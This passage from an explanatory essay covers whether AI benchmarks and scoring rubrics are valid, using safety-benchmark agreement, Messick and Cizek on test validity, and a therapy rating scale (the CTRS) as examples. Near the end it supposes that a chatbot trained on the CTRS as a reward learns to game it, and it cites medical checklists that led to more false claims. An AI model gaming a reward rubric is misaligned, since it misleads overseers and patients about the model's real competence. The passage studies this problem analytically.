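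Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability.

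Model rankings on one widely used test of social bias, scored by accuracy, were closer to rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. Training on this test might therefore improve a model's reasoning without reducing its bias. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between two benchmarks can also mean that they define a concept differently, and both definitions may be reasonable.

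Designing a test for AI therefore doesn't by itself solve the validity problem. For a developer training a therapy chatbot now, the CTRS is still a better starting point than a new scale with no record, because at least its weaknesses are known. But it lacks items for faults that human therapists rarely have, such as asking a distressed patient a hundred questions. Those items need to come from observing models, and they need the same validation as any others.

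### Does using a score change what it means?

Messick argued that the consequences of using a score bear on its validity. If people are harmed because a test left out something important or measured something irrelevant, the harm is evidence that the score doesn't mean what its users thought. But if a fair exam shows that one school teaches badly, the unwelcome result is a problem for policy and doesn't make the exam invalid.

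By this standard, what happens during training is evidence about the rubric. If Mahmoud and colleagues are right that the medical checklists' bias towards adding things led to more false claims, the checklists have a validity problem in Messick's sense. If a clinic dismissed its therapists because a chatbot was competent, that would also be serious, but it wouldn't show that anyone had scored the chatbot wrongly.

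Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that Messick's definition of validity combines the question of what scores mean with the separate question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. Strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement that Messick's definition calls for.

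Both sides use the PSA blood test as an example. The test is strongly associated with prostate cancer, but screening healthy men with it leads to unnecessary biopsies. For Cook and Hatala, this shows that a test can be useful for one purpose and not for another. Cizek quotes a colleague who considers the accuracy of the reading and the consequences of treatment separate issues. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends judging validity for particular uses and sees Kane's approach as a practical way to do it.

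Under Cizek's distinction, the CTRS can remain a reasonable way to rate human therapists even if a chatbot learns to game it. But when the score is used as a reward, the policy adapts to it, so the same score can mean less at the end of training than it did at the start. Cizek's claim that using a score typically leaves its meaning unchanged therefore doesn't hold for rewards, though it does for a blood test, because a man's PSA level doesn't adapt to the doctor's cut-off.
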